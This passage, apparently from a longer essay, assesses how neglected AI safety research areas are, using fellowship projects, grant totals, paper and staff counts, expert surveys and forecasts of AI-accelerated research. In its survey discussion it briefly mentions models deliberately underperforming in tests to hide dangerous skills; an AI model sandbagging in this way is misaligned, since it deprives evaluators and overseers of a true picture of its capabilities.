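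Fellowships give a more current picture of where newcomers are going. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg gathered the projects and mentors that four training programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) had advertised, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a bet on the research that the next group of researchers should learn. Labelling projects avoids a weakness of the staff list, since a project is usually about one thing and an organisation may do many. But mentors have to offer work that a beginner can finish in a few months, which probably favours small experiments on existing models over long theoretical problems. A count of projects may therefore have the same slant as a count of conference papers.

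### Grants and expected donations

Funding has recently grown much faster than the number of staff did in the years up to 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, according to the 2025 headcount.

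These totals cover the whole portfolio, but the largest grants give some idea of which areas benefit. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that combines alignment theory with experiments. Redwood Research, known for its work on control, will get more than $70 million over two years. A further $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

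The grant to Resolution is almost as large as everything Coefficient Giving committed to this portfolio in 2024. On the 2025 staff list, agent foundations had eight FTEs and a separate category for theoretical safety research had four. Alignment theory was neglected by that count, but it could be far from neglected in 2027. Agent foundations could still stay small while theory as a whole becomes well funded, because Resolution's programme is different from agent foundations.

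A grant pays for future work, some of which may never happen. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Resolution also plans to spend money on AI systems that do part of the theoretical reasoning. Headcounts won't include that work, so they will understate effort most in the areas where AI systems are most useful as researchers.

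*A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely align and that one tends to follow the other by years. Because papers take time to publish, an area with large grants and few papers may be about to grow, while one with many papers and few new grants may be in decline.

AI safety also has few grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants and would soon be directing more than $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, because of this shortage, much of the new money might take years to spend. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, says its growth is limited mainly by staff time and thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them.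 It also encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries. If grants to an area doubled, the number of researchers could therefore grow by much less.

Much larger sums may follow as AI companies sell shares to the public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger said this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. The figure covers every cause from universities to food banks, and nobody knows what fraction would go to AI safety. A 5% share would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

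Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value within two years. Employees of those companies and the OpenAI Foundation would then have much less to give, and Chen suspects that the fortunes of established safety donors also depend heavily on AI. One commenter thought such a loss might not matter much, because funding could be worth far less if AI had stalled. Either way, it is too early to count the expected donations as effort in any area.

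Grant totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Resolution describes the gap in capital between nonprofits and the leading companies as enormous. An area that several companies work on internally could look underfunded to someone who sees only the grants.

### The same areas under different measures

The table shows the two paper counts beside the 2025 staff list, leaving out organisations that had closed by then. In the paper columns, "evaluations" covers only dangerous-capability evaluations.

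| Area | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) | FTEs on the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 | 122 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 | no category |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 | no category |
| Evaluations | 55 | 11 | 100 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 | 8 |
| Control | 9 | 2 | 11 |
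| AI welfare | 2 | 1 | no category |

Each area's staff figure is the total across its organisations. Interpretability has 122 FTEs at ten organisations, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire, a start-up. Evaluations has 100, with 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. Agent foundations has eight, spread across three small groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have added another ten, but according to the list its technical research ended in 2024.

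Interpretability is 1.2 times the size of evaluations by staff, 12 times by papers at the three conferences, and 69 times by Silva's count. If the two areas were equally important and tractable and returns were logarithmic, a newcomer would do 1.2, 12 or 69 times as much good in evaluations as in interpretability, depending on the measure. Even a factor of 69 equals only about 3.7 points in 80,000 Hours' scoring, just short of the four-point gap the organisation looks for.

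Some of the disagreement comes from how the two kinds of researcher publish. Interpretability is popular in universities, where careers depend on conference papers. The staff list misses most university researchers. Organisations that test models for companies and governments often publish their results as reports, which neither count of papers includes.

The list and the table also define "evaluations" differently. The list includes any organisation whose main work is testing models, while the table includes only papers about dangerous capabilities. Silva has separate categories for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, and for auditing, with 13. If these count as evaluations too, the total rises from 11 papers to 115, and interpretability has less than seven times as many papers as evaluations, rather than 69 times as many.

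The staff ratio of 1.2 is no more reliable, because the list assigns each organisation a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count towards interpretability, although the company also works on alignment training and evaluations. If half of them did other work, the total for interpretability would be 102, almost the same as for evaluations. If none of them worked on interpretability, evaluations would be the larger area. The UK institute's 50 FTEs are also counted in a single category, so the same uncertainty applies to them.

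Interpretability probably receives more effort than evaluations, since the list omits more interpretability researchers than evaluations researchers. Counting conference papers exaggerates the difference, because most of what evaluators produce doesn't appear at conferences. The ratio of effort on interpretability to effort on evaluations seems likely to be between 1.2 and 12, so the difference could be too small to matter or large enough to decide where a newcomer should go.

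The comparison holds up better for agent foundations, which is small by every measure in the table. Its low staff and paper counts come from sources with different blind spots, so it is safe to say that few people work on it. Control is harder to judge. It has hardly any conference papers, and Redwood accounted for ten of its 11 FTEs in 2025, but Redwood's new grant could make control one of the better-funded areas. Paper counts are weak evidence about AI welfare, because researchers who study whether machines can suffer may publish in philosophy journals instead.

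### Where one area ends and another begins

There is no agreed number of alignment areas. The two counts of papers use 17 and 19 subdomains. The *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), divides technical safety into 21 areas. The 2025 staff list has 17 categories of its own, most of which have no counterpart in the classification of conference papers.

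Several of the list's categories cover a single organisation. "Brain-like AGI safety", the study of how to make AI safe if it works like a human brain, has one FTE, and so does "provably safe AI". By headcount, brain-like AGI safety is 122 times as neglected as interpretability, but that ratio depends on how finely the list divides the field. Any researcher with an unusual programme can have a category to themselves, and interpretability would also split into many tiny areas if the list separated people by the kind of model or method they study.

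In the earlier example, a newcomer to the area with 100 researchers did 1 unit of good. Dividing that area into ten equal parts with 10 researchers each would not change this. A newcomer would then increase the effort in one part by 10%, which would solve 1% of its problem instead of 0.1%, but each part's problem is worth only 100 units instead of 1,000.

The mistake is to combine the small headcount of the part with the importance of the whole, which in the example makes the newcomer seem to do 10 units of good instead of 1. It is easy to make this mistake in words. Someone might point out that preventing AI systems from deceiving people is vital and that only three people study one way of detecting deception, but those three are only the people working on one approach to a large problem. Experts who rate research areas can make the same mistake, because they have to score whichever areas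 the survey lists.

Dividing an area is sometimes justified. If a solution needs several components and is worthless if any one is missing, the missing component can be worth nearly as much as the whole, so it makes sense to count only the people working on that component. A safety case for a new model might need both a test for deception and a way to check that the model hasn't recognised the test. If a hundred people work on the first and two on the second, counting them as one area of 102 people hides the shortage in the second.

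Researchers in neighbouring areas may also be solving the same easy problems. A method for finding deception inside a model, for example, is a result in interpretability, but it also solves part of the problem of scheming (an AI's covert pursuit of its own aims). The three-conference classification has 34 papers on scheming and deception and 657 on interpretability. Because some of the 657 also contribute to work on scheming, counting only the 34 overestimates how much is left to find.

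Counts by category can understate neglect in large categories and overstate it in small ones. Miscellaneous technical research, with 210 FTEs, is one of the best-staffed categories on the list, but it might include whole topics that nobody studies.

### The split between safety and ethics

The boundary around safety itself affects the counts most. Roytburg and Miller describe two research communities that both want AI to serve human values. Safety researchers mostly treat alignment as a problem of control and worry about catastrophes from very capable systems. Ethics researchers mostly treat it as a problem of justice and study harms from existing systems, such as discrimination. Critics of safety research complain that speculative risks draw money and talent away from people who are suffering now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into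 a training process.

Roytburg and Miller measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics research in 6,442 papers, which they selected using lists of keywords and a language model. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were a mix of both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same group. A chain of at most five such links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the researchers' labels were shuffled at random.

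These results are good evidence of a divide, but the divide is less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests. About half of authors with two or more papers counted as mixed, because their work used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration is a feature of academic networks rather than of the divide.

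How large AI safety and AI ethics look depends on how they are defined. Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and formal verification in safety. Silva uses the narrower definition in AI companies' safety policies, which centres on misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Among papers that appear in both studies, Silva also labelled as ethics 81% of those that Roytburg and Miller had, but labelled as safety only 27% of those they had. Silva classed most of the remaining safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Safety therefore looks several times as crowded in Roytburg and Miller's study as in Silva's.

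Work that falls between the two communities can go unnoticed. Silva found 254 papers that focus on race, and more than half of them appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. Some of this research examines safety's own methods and shows, for instance, that filters for toxic language and some kinds of alignment training disadvantage people who use African American English. Silva acknowledges that the classification rules put most studies of social bias under ethics, so the labels alone are weak evidence. But only three of the 254 abstracts described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and that count doesn't depend on the classification rules.

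The three-conference classification also has no subdomain, among its 17, for the question of what an AI system ought to value. A paper about whose values should guide a model would have to go under alignment training or governance, or outside safety under ethics and fairness. Silva has a heading for normative and philosophical foundations, with 313 papers, but places it within ethics. If it were part of safety, it would be the fourth-largest of the 20 subdomains, well ahead of scalable oversight. However, the heading is broad, and many of those papers may have little to do with alignment targets for advanced AI.

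The closest category on the staff list is "value learning". It contains one organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, which has three FTEs and developed the moral graph. University philosophers who write about the same questions aren't on the list.

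## Asking experts to score research areas

Counts of papers, staff and grants can show that few people work on agent foundations, but not whether more people working on it would achieve much. Experts can judge that by estimating how much harm a solution would prevent and whether extra money would bring it closer. They may also know about unpublished work inside companies. But their answers depend heavily on who they are and exactly what they are asked.

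### Critch's scores for ten areas

In 2020, Critch gave ten research areas marks out of ten. He scored how much contributions to each area would help prevent AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction, how much a researcher with that aim would learn by working in the area, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020. He also forecast how neglected it would be in 2030. The table shows six of the ten areas.

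| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

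Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and says he reached them with almost no deference to other researchers.

Critch's neglect score compares the technical progress researchers have made in an area with the progress he thinks the world needs, rather than measuring how few people work there. He explicitly excludes "buzz", although buzz can lead to progress later by attracting people. A large, active field can therefore get a high score. Human-robot interaction was already well established in 2020, but Critch gave it 4 because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it. He adds that readers who care about neglect because they want to shape a small field should use 3 instead.

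This definition makes the scores hard to use in the three-factor formula. Critch does not combine his helpfulness and neglect scores, and multiplying them would count some of an area's importance twice, because how much progress the world needs in an area depends partly on how much that area matters.

The helpfulness scores also need careful reading, because they account for the harm that research can do. Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, scores 1. Critch expects companies to use it mainly to sell products and to release powerful systems sooner, which would leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. Agent foundations scores 3, but this averages over very different uses, so a researcher who chooses projects carefully could do much better. Critch thinks work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, while a better theory of human decisions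 could also help advertisers manipulate the public.

Critch's forecasts are broadly consistent with the paper counts so far. He expected interpretability to become much less neglected because companies would need to understand their systems to develop them faster, and by 2026 it had more papers than any other safety subdomain. He expected commercial demand to keep preference learning crowded, and alignment training, which relies on preference learning, came second. He expected little growth in agent foundations at universities, and the number of conference papers on it has barely risen since 2020. He also estimated that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute produced about half of the world's progress in agent foundations. The institute has ended its technical research, so even the small improvement he forecast, from 8 to 7, may be optimistic. His forecast for accountability is harder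 to check because the classification of conference papers has no category for it, and much of the relevant work would fall under ethics.

The paper counts support Critch's view of where researchers would go, but they don't test his forecasts of neglect as he defined it. Interpretability could have hundreds of papers and still be far from what safety requires. To find out, someone would have to compare what interpretability tools can do with what they would need to do for safety.

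A later set of scores shows how much the definition of neglect matters. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts by Hendrycks and colleagues, gave areas of machine-learning safety one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Transparency, which is roughly the same area as interpretability, got one dot for neglectedness, although Critch had given interpretability 6 out of 10 two years earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues cited its large community and tens of millions of dollars from an American defence research agency. They also gave it one dot for tractability, because they thought it had repeatedly missed its own goals. The two scores could both be right, because Critch's definition counts a field with many researchers and few results as neglected, while theirs does not.

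At the other extreme, they gave automated moral philosophy (building AI systems that do research in ethics) one dot for tractability and three for neglectedness, because nobody was working on it. Moral decision-making, which had a handful of researchers, got two dots for tractability and three for neglectedness. Importance scores hardly affected the comparison, since eight of the nine areas under alignment, robustness and monitoring got three dots.

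### The 2025 survey

One person's scores may reflect unusual opinions, so it makes sense to ask more people. The largest attempt to rank technical research areas this way is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It lists 105 areas of AI reliability and security research in 20 categories. The team invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of those invited rated at least one area.

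Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise. For each area in those categories, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). One, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage. The other, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

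O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability to get its "promise", a score of at most 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76. The table shows the top six and some lower areas that are relevant to the case for philosophy and theory.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
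|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
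| 6 | Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |
| 37 | Justifying value choices for alignment | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 | 4 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

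The top-ranked area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Most of the other leading areas involve testing or monitoring models for dangerous behaviour. Work on interactions between many AI systems also did well, with all six of its areas in the top 30.

Theoretical areas ranked low. The bottom three were all mathematical work on how neural networks learn. The two areas closest to agent foundations, decision theory and embedded agency (how an agent can reason about itself as part of the world it acts in), ranked 53rd and 59th.

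The results for work on values are mixed. "Manage conflicts between different values" came tenth, but the description respondents saw was about techniques such as multi-objective optimisation, which trains a system towards several goals at once, and frameworks for deliberation. Its high rank is therefore not clear support for normative research. The area closest to the normative question, "justify value choices for alignment", came 37th, in the middle of the ranking. It covers the philosophical reasons for giving an AI system some values rather than others.

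O'Brien and colleagues say that their 15 most promising areas all averaged at least 4 on both questions, but those in 11th and 12th place averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. Under the stated rule, two other areas would have replaced them. One is pluralistic value alignment, which tries to accommodate several value systems at once and came 19th in the full ranking. This slightly favours work on values.

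### How far to trust the ranking

With so few ratings, one person can change an area's rank a lot. Four people rated the management of value conflicts. If one of them had scored it a point lower on both questions, its promise score would have fallen from 18 to 15.94 and it would have tied for 20th. If one had scored it a point higher on both, it would have tied for third.

The ratings of related areas aren't independent either. Because respondents picked whole categories, the same three or four people probably rated the evaluation areas ranked second, third and fifth. Each of the five areas to do with values also had four raters, probably the same four. Nobody had to compare areas in different categories. If the evaluation specialists scored generously and the theorists strictly, evaluations would rank higher even if both groups would have agreed on every comparison.

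The most reliable result is therefore the score for detecting latent capabilities, which did not rank first. These capabilities include dangerous skills that a model hides by deliberately underperforming in tests. Sixteen people rated this area, and they gave it high marks and mostly agreed with each other. This is good evidence that people who work on evaluations think more money would help, but weaker evidence that evaluations deserve the money more than something else.

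People may also overrate their own fields, because they tend not to spend years on a topic they think is unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who had written about the areas in the survey and asked them to rate the ones they knew, so this bias could affect almost every score. They couldn't check for it because the survey was anonymous. They suggest that future surveys record each respondent's field so that researchers can compare insiders' ratings with outsiders'.

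CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) is a smaller exercise that offers a rough comparison of that kind. A panel of 14 researchers and a larger group of online voters responded to the same statements on a scale from −5 to +5. CaML, a group that works on making AI systems compassionate, acknowledges that most of the panel focuses on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The panel averaged +1.2 and the voters −1.2 on the statement that work on s-risks from AI is more important at the margin than work on existential risks. The panel may have been right, since its members had thought more about the subject. But a funder who asked only the panel would have got the opposite answer from one who asked the voters.

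In agent foundations, decision theory and embedded agency each scored only slightly above 3 for tractability, even though the ten or eleven people who rated them had chosen theoretical work as an area of their expertise. That is some evidence against these areas, and it comes from more people than the scores of most areas in the top ten. However, the question was about measurable progress within two years, which is a hard test for theory. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their definitions put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. They list separately some areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million, including eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows).

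Averages can also hide sharp disagreement. Twelve people rated the importance of designing AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically. The average was 3.92, close to "agree", but respondents disagreed about this area more than any other. Feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, ranked 60th and was almost as divisive. In such cases, the critics' reasons are more useful than the average. An experiment might settle the matter if critics think the method cannot work, but probably not if they expect a different kind of AI system to be built.

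Researchers may not learn much from average scores. In an older survey, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers predicted quite accurately how promising their colleagues would find various research directions. They also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment. If researchers already know which areas their colleagues favour, a ranking by average opinion is unlikely to identify one the field has wrongly overlooked. A minority with good reasons for disagreeing might be a better guide.

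### What the scores leave out

A five-point scale cannot express large differences. Research that might prevent human extinction and research that might prevent an accident with 200 deaths could both get 5 for importance, because both exceed the threshold for severe harm. The highest possible tractability score is only five times the lowest, whereas even the optimistic argument about tractability allows for hundredfold differences. In the final ranking, the best area is rated less than five times as promising as the worst, but this doesn't show that $10 million would do at most five times as much good there.

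A smaller problem is that multiplying the ratings treats "agree" (4) as worth twice as much as "disagree" (2), though no respondent said it was. If the scale had run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, protecting model weights through stricter access controls would have dropped from 44th to 48th. The top of the list would have changed little, so the compressed scale matters more than the multiplication. The logarithmic scores that 80,000 Hours uses avoid both problems.

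O'Brien and colleagues also didn't ask how neglected each area was, though in principle they didn't need to. Their tractability question was about a fixed sum of money, and if returns diminish, that sum should achieve more in a neglected area than in a crowded one. An ideal respondent would already have allowed for this, so dividing the scores by the number of people working in each area would count neglect twice.

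The question was too loose to show which areas are neglected. An extra $10 million could lead to "significant, measurable" progress in both a crowded area and an empty one, even if it solved a much larger share of the problem in the empty one. Measurable progress can also mean a better benchmark rather than a safer model. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that dangerous-capability evaluations are still underfunded relative to their importance, but their direct evidence is thin. Of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work, only five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle.

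The fixed sum also makes the ranking more useful to donors than to individuals. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $10 million funds 20 for two years. That would increase the evaluations staff on the 2025 list by a fifth and more than triple the staff in agent foundations. A single newcomer would change either area much less. The answers are nearly two years old, and funding has grown so much since that another $10 million may now buy something quite different.

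### The areas without a rank

The rule that removed 29 areas could be a serious problem for anyone looking for neglected research. An area with few researchers has few people who feel qualified to rate it, so it is more likely to disappear from the results. The appendix to the survey lists the areas that disappeared:

- all six on fairness
- all five on ethics
- all five on privacy
- all four on accountability
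- all four on the safety of systems other than language models, such as robots
- four of the seven on how language models learn, reason and improve with scale
- one of the four on evaluations for specific dangers, namely tests of whether AI can automate AI research

Some of the unranked areas are certainly not small. Fairness and privacy, for example, are established academic fields, and their absence reflects who answered the survey. Of the 43 respondents who gave their background, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science. O'Brien and colleagues had sent invitations fairly evenly across the categories, and they contacted 45 more people when some categories attracted few responses. Some categories still had too few respondents to be ranked, so a missing rank doesn't necessarily mean that few researchers work in an area.

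Other areas without survey results could plausibly be neglected. Four concern accountability, including ways to prevent a few organisations from controlling AI. Accountability looks best in Critch's 2020 table, with his joint highest score for helpfulness and his second-highest for neglect. Five concern ethics, including how to keep a system's ethical behaviour stable over long periods. Another compares conflicting definitions of fairness and the moral trade-offs between them, which is a normative question even though the survey lists it under fairness.

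Areas left off the list are at an even greater disadvantage. The 105 areas do not include AI welfare or metaphilosophy, partly because O'Brien and colleagues restricted the survey to technical work on or around models. Respondents suggested 16 more directions, which nobody rated. The survey can therefore help a funder choose among familiar technical areas, but a philosophical area's absence from the top of the ranking is not evidence against it.

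### Expert rankings from 2026

The closest equivalents from 2026 rank security measures and risks rather than alignment research areas. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes neglect into account. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored ways to improve AI security, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The paper gives one ranking by importance and another by cost-effectiveness, which compares importance with the effort an area requires and how much others are already addressing it.

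The top ten areas for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness have only two in common, the sharing of information about security incidents and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance but isn't among the ten most cost-effective areas. An online hub for security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Importance alone would clearly have been a poor guide to cost-effectiveness. But the second ranking combines effort with neglect, so the lists don't show how much difference neglect made. Low effort probably explains much of the change, since the hub and a standard vocabulary, which ranked ninth, both take little work to produce.

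Gekker and colleagues also disclose a possible financial conflict of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. RAND, the research institute where several of the others work, asked independent reviewers to check whether financial interests had influenced the recommendations. Similar conflicts could affect scores for alignment research, because many of the people who know an area best also apply for grants in it.

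*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks, with more than five times as many people as the 2025 survey and fewer than a quarter as many items, so no rank was decided by only three or four people. The experts gave their ratings over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. They rated how likely and how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not whether anyone could reduce it, so the results bear on importance but not on tractability. The paper recommends a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable the possible remedies are. The experts also disagreed more about misalignment, AI welfare and the concentration of power, for which there is no past record to check estimates against, so more participants may not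 bring more agreement on the risks that matter most to alignment researchers.

CaML asked people to vote on the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, and it divided the online voters more than any other statement. Their comments suggest that those who agreed tended to compare the attention the subject gets with the amount of suffering at stake, while those who disagreed compared it with the attention most people would give the subject. Voters could therefore agree on how many people work on the subject and still vote in opposite ways.

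Clearer wording can remove some of this confusion. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a follow-up from July 2026, specified that one question was about where the next dollar would do most good, not which area was more important overall. That is much closer to what a funder needs to know. But under another note, voters had to count non-human suffering as neglected if they thought this was true of either animals or digital minds, so someone who wanted more research on AI welfare and someone who wanted more on farm animals would have given the same answer.

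## Predicting which work will be done anyway

An area with ten researchers today may have two hundred by the time anyone needs its results. Someone who joined because it was small would then have made little difference, even if the headcount was accurate when they joined. Assessments of neglect should therefore be based on the total effort an area will have received by the time its results are needed.

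Suppose two new research areas have equally important and equally tractable problems, with logarithmic returns to effort in both. One has 10 researchers and doubles in size every year, while the other stays at 100. The value of an extra researcher-year in either area is inversely proportional to the total effort that area receives before the deadline, so which area would benefit more depends on when the deadline falls.

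| Years until the deadline | Total effort in the growing area (researcher-years) | Total effort in the static area (researcher-years) | Value of an extra year in the growing area, relative to the static one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| 3 | 70 | 300 | 4.3 times |
| 5 | 310 | 500 | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 630 | 600 | 0.95 times |
| 7 | 1,270 | 700 | 0.55 times |

The small, growing area has more staff than the larger one from the fifth year, and has received more total effort from the sixth. If the results will matter in seven years, a newcomer would do better to join the larger area, even though it is ten times as crowded today. The small area is still more than four times better if the results will matter in three years. A forecast of growth is therefore not much use without a guess about when the results will matter.

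The same reasoning applies to a single project. People in effective altruism call it replaceability, meaning that someone's contribution is the difference between what happens with them and what would have happened without them. If a company would have developed the same method a year later, the contribution is having the method a year earlier, plus whatever the company's researchers do with the time they save.

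The table gives the same value to a year of early work as to a year of later work, which is often wrong. An early researcher may choose the questions that everyone else takes up, or may attract researchers who would not otherwise have come, and it would be a mistake to count them as competition. But later researchers have better tools and can experiment on models closer to the dangerous ones.

Past growth is a poor guide to future growth, because no area doubles every year for long. To predict whether work will be done anyway, it helps to consider whether companies could profit from it, whether AI systems could do it cheaply, and whether the people in charge could come to see the problem as serious.

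### Commercial incentives

Critch based many of his 2020 forecasts on what companies would pay for. His clearest case is robustness to changing conditions, which is a system's ability to keep working in circumstances unlike those it was trained in. For example, a delivery robot trained only on dry pavements has to cope with snow before anyone can sell it in Norway. Critch thinks such robustness has never been especially neglected in the history of automation and never will be, because companies can't launch products without it. He scored its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and forecast 1 for 2030. If he is right, an extra safety researcher in this area mostly does work that a company would have paid for anyway.

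He also expected multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting, to fall from 4 to 0 over the decade, because the interactions are useful training material. He based these forecasts on reasoning rather than measurement. The counts of conference papers can't be used to test the robustness forecast, because most robustness work is probably counted under reliability rather than safety.

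Critch used similar reasoning to identify work that companies would leave undone. He expected research on the side effects of AI systems to stay fairly neglected, scoring its neglect at 5 for 2020 and 4 for 2030. Courts can punish a company whose product injures someone, so companies have a reason to prevent such injuries. The law deals much less well with harms that several parties cause together when nobody is clearly responsible. A company could sell its product legally without addressing these joint harms, which Critch considers the hardest kind to avoid.

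Commercial demand can also support only part of a research area. Within robustness, Critch praised a paper by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that drew on how robust human institutions work and had eight citations at the time. In interpretability, the tools that help a company's developers work faster may not be the ones a regulator would need to find out whether a model is deceiving people. A funder who expects companies to pay for interpretability can still look for parts that no product depends on.

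Companies respond to pressure from governments, the public and their own employees as well as from customers. Critch calls this governance demand, and thinks technical research can create it. Legislators seldom require something that looks impossible, and a company can more easily call a demand unreasonable if the necessary method is ten years of research away than if it is one year away. An honest partial solution, published early, can therefore make a law possible, and the law then obliges companies to fund the rest of the work. Critch considers this the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety. In such cases, a forecast that companies will eventually do the work may be true only because someone else started it, so the early researcher is much harder to replace than the forecast suggests.

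Companies have little commercial reason to study what an AI system should ultimately value. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or refuses a harmless request, so companies pay to fix those problems. But customers are unlikely to cancel a subscription because the developer has no defensible view of how to weigh the interests of future generations. Laws could give companies a reason to do this work, but first someone would have to propose a requirement that a company could meet.

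### Research by AI systems

Automation can add effort to an area without adding people. AI systems now prove major theorems and do part of the research at the leading AI companies. The most detailed public evidence on the resulting speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

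*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main finding, which is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The acceleration seems fairly well established, but its size is much less certain.

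Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. She is at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both computing power and the quality of the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

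rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase in total. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with this, but staff impressions and a simple model are both weak evidence, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

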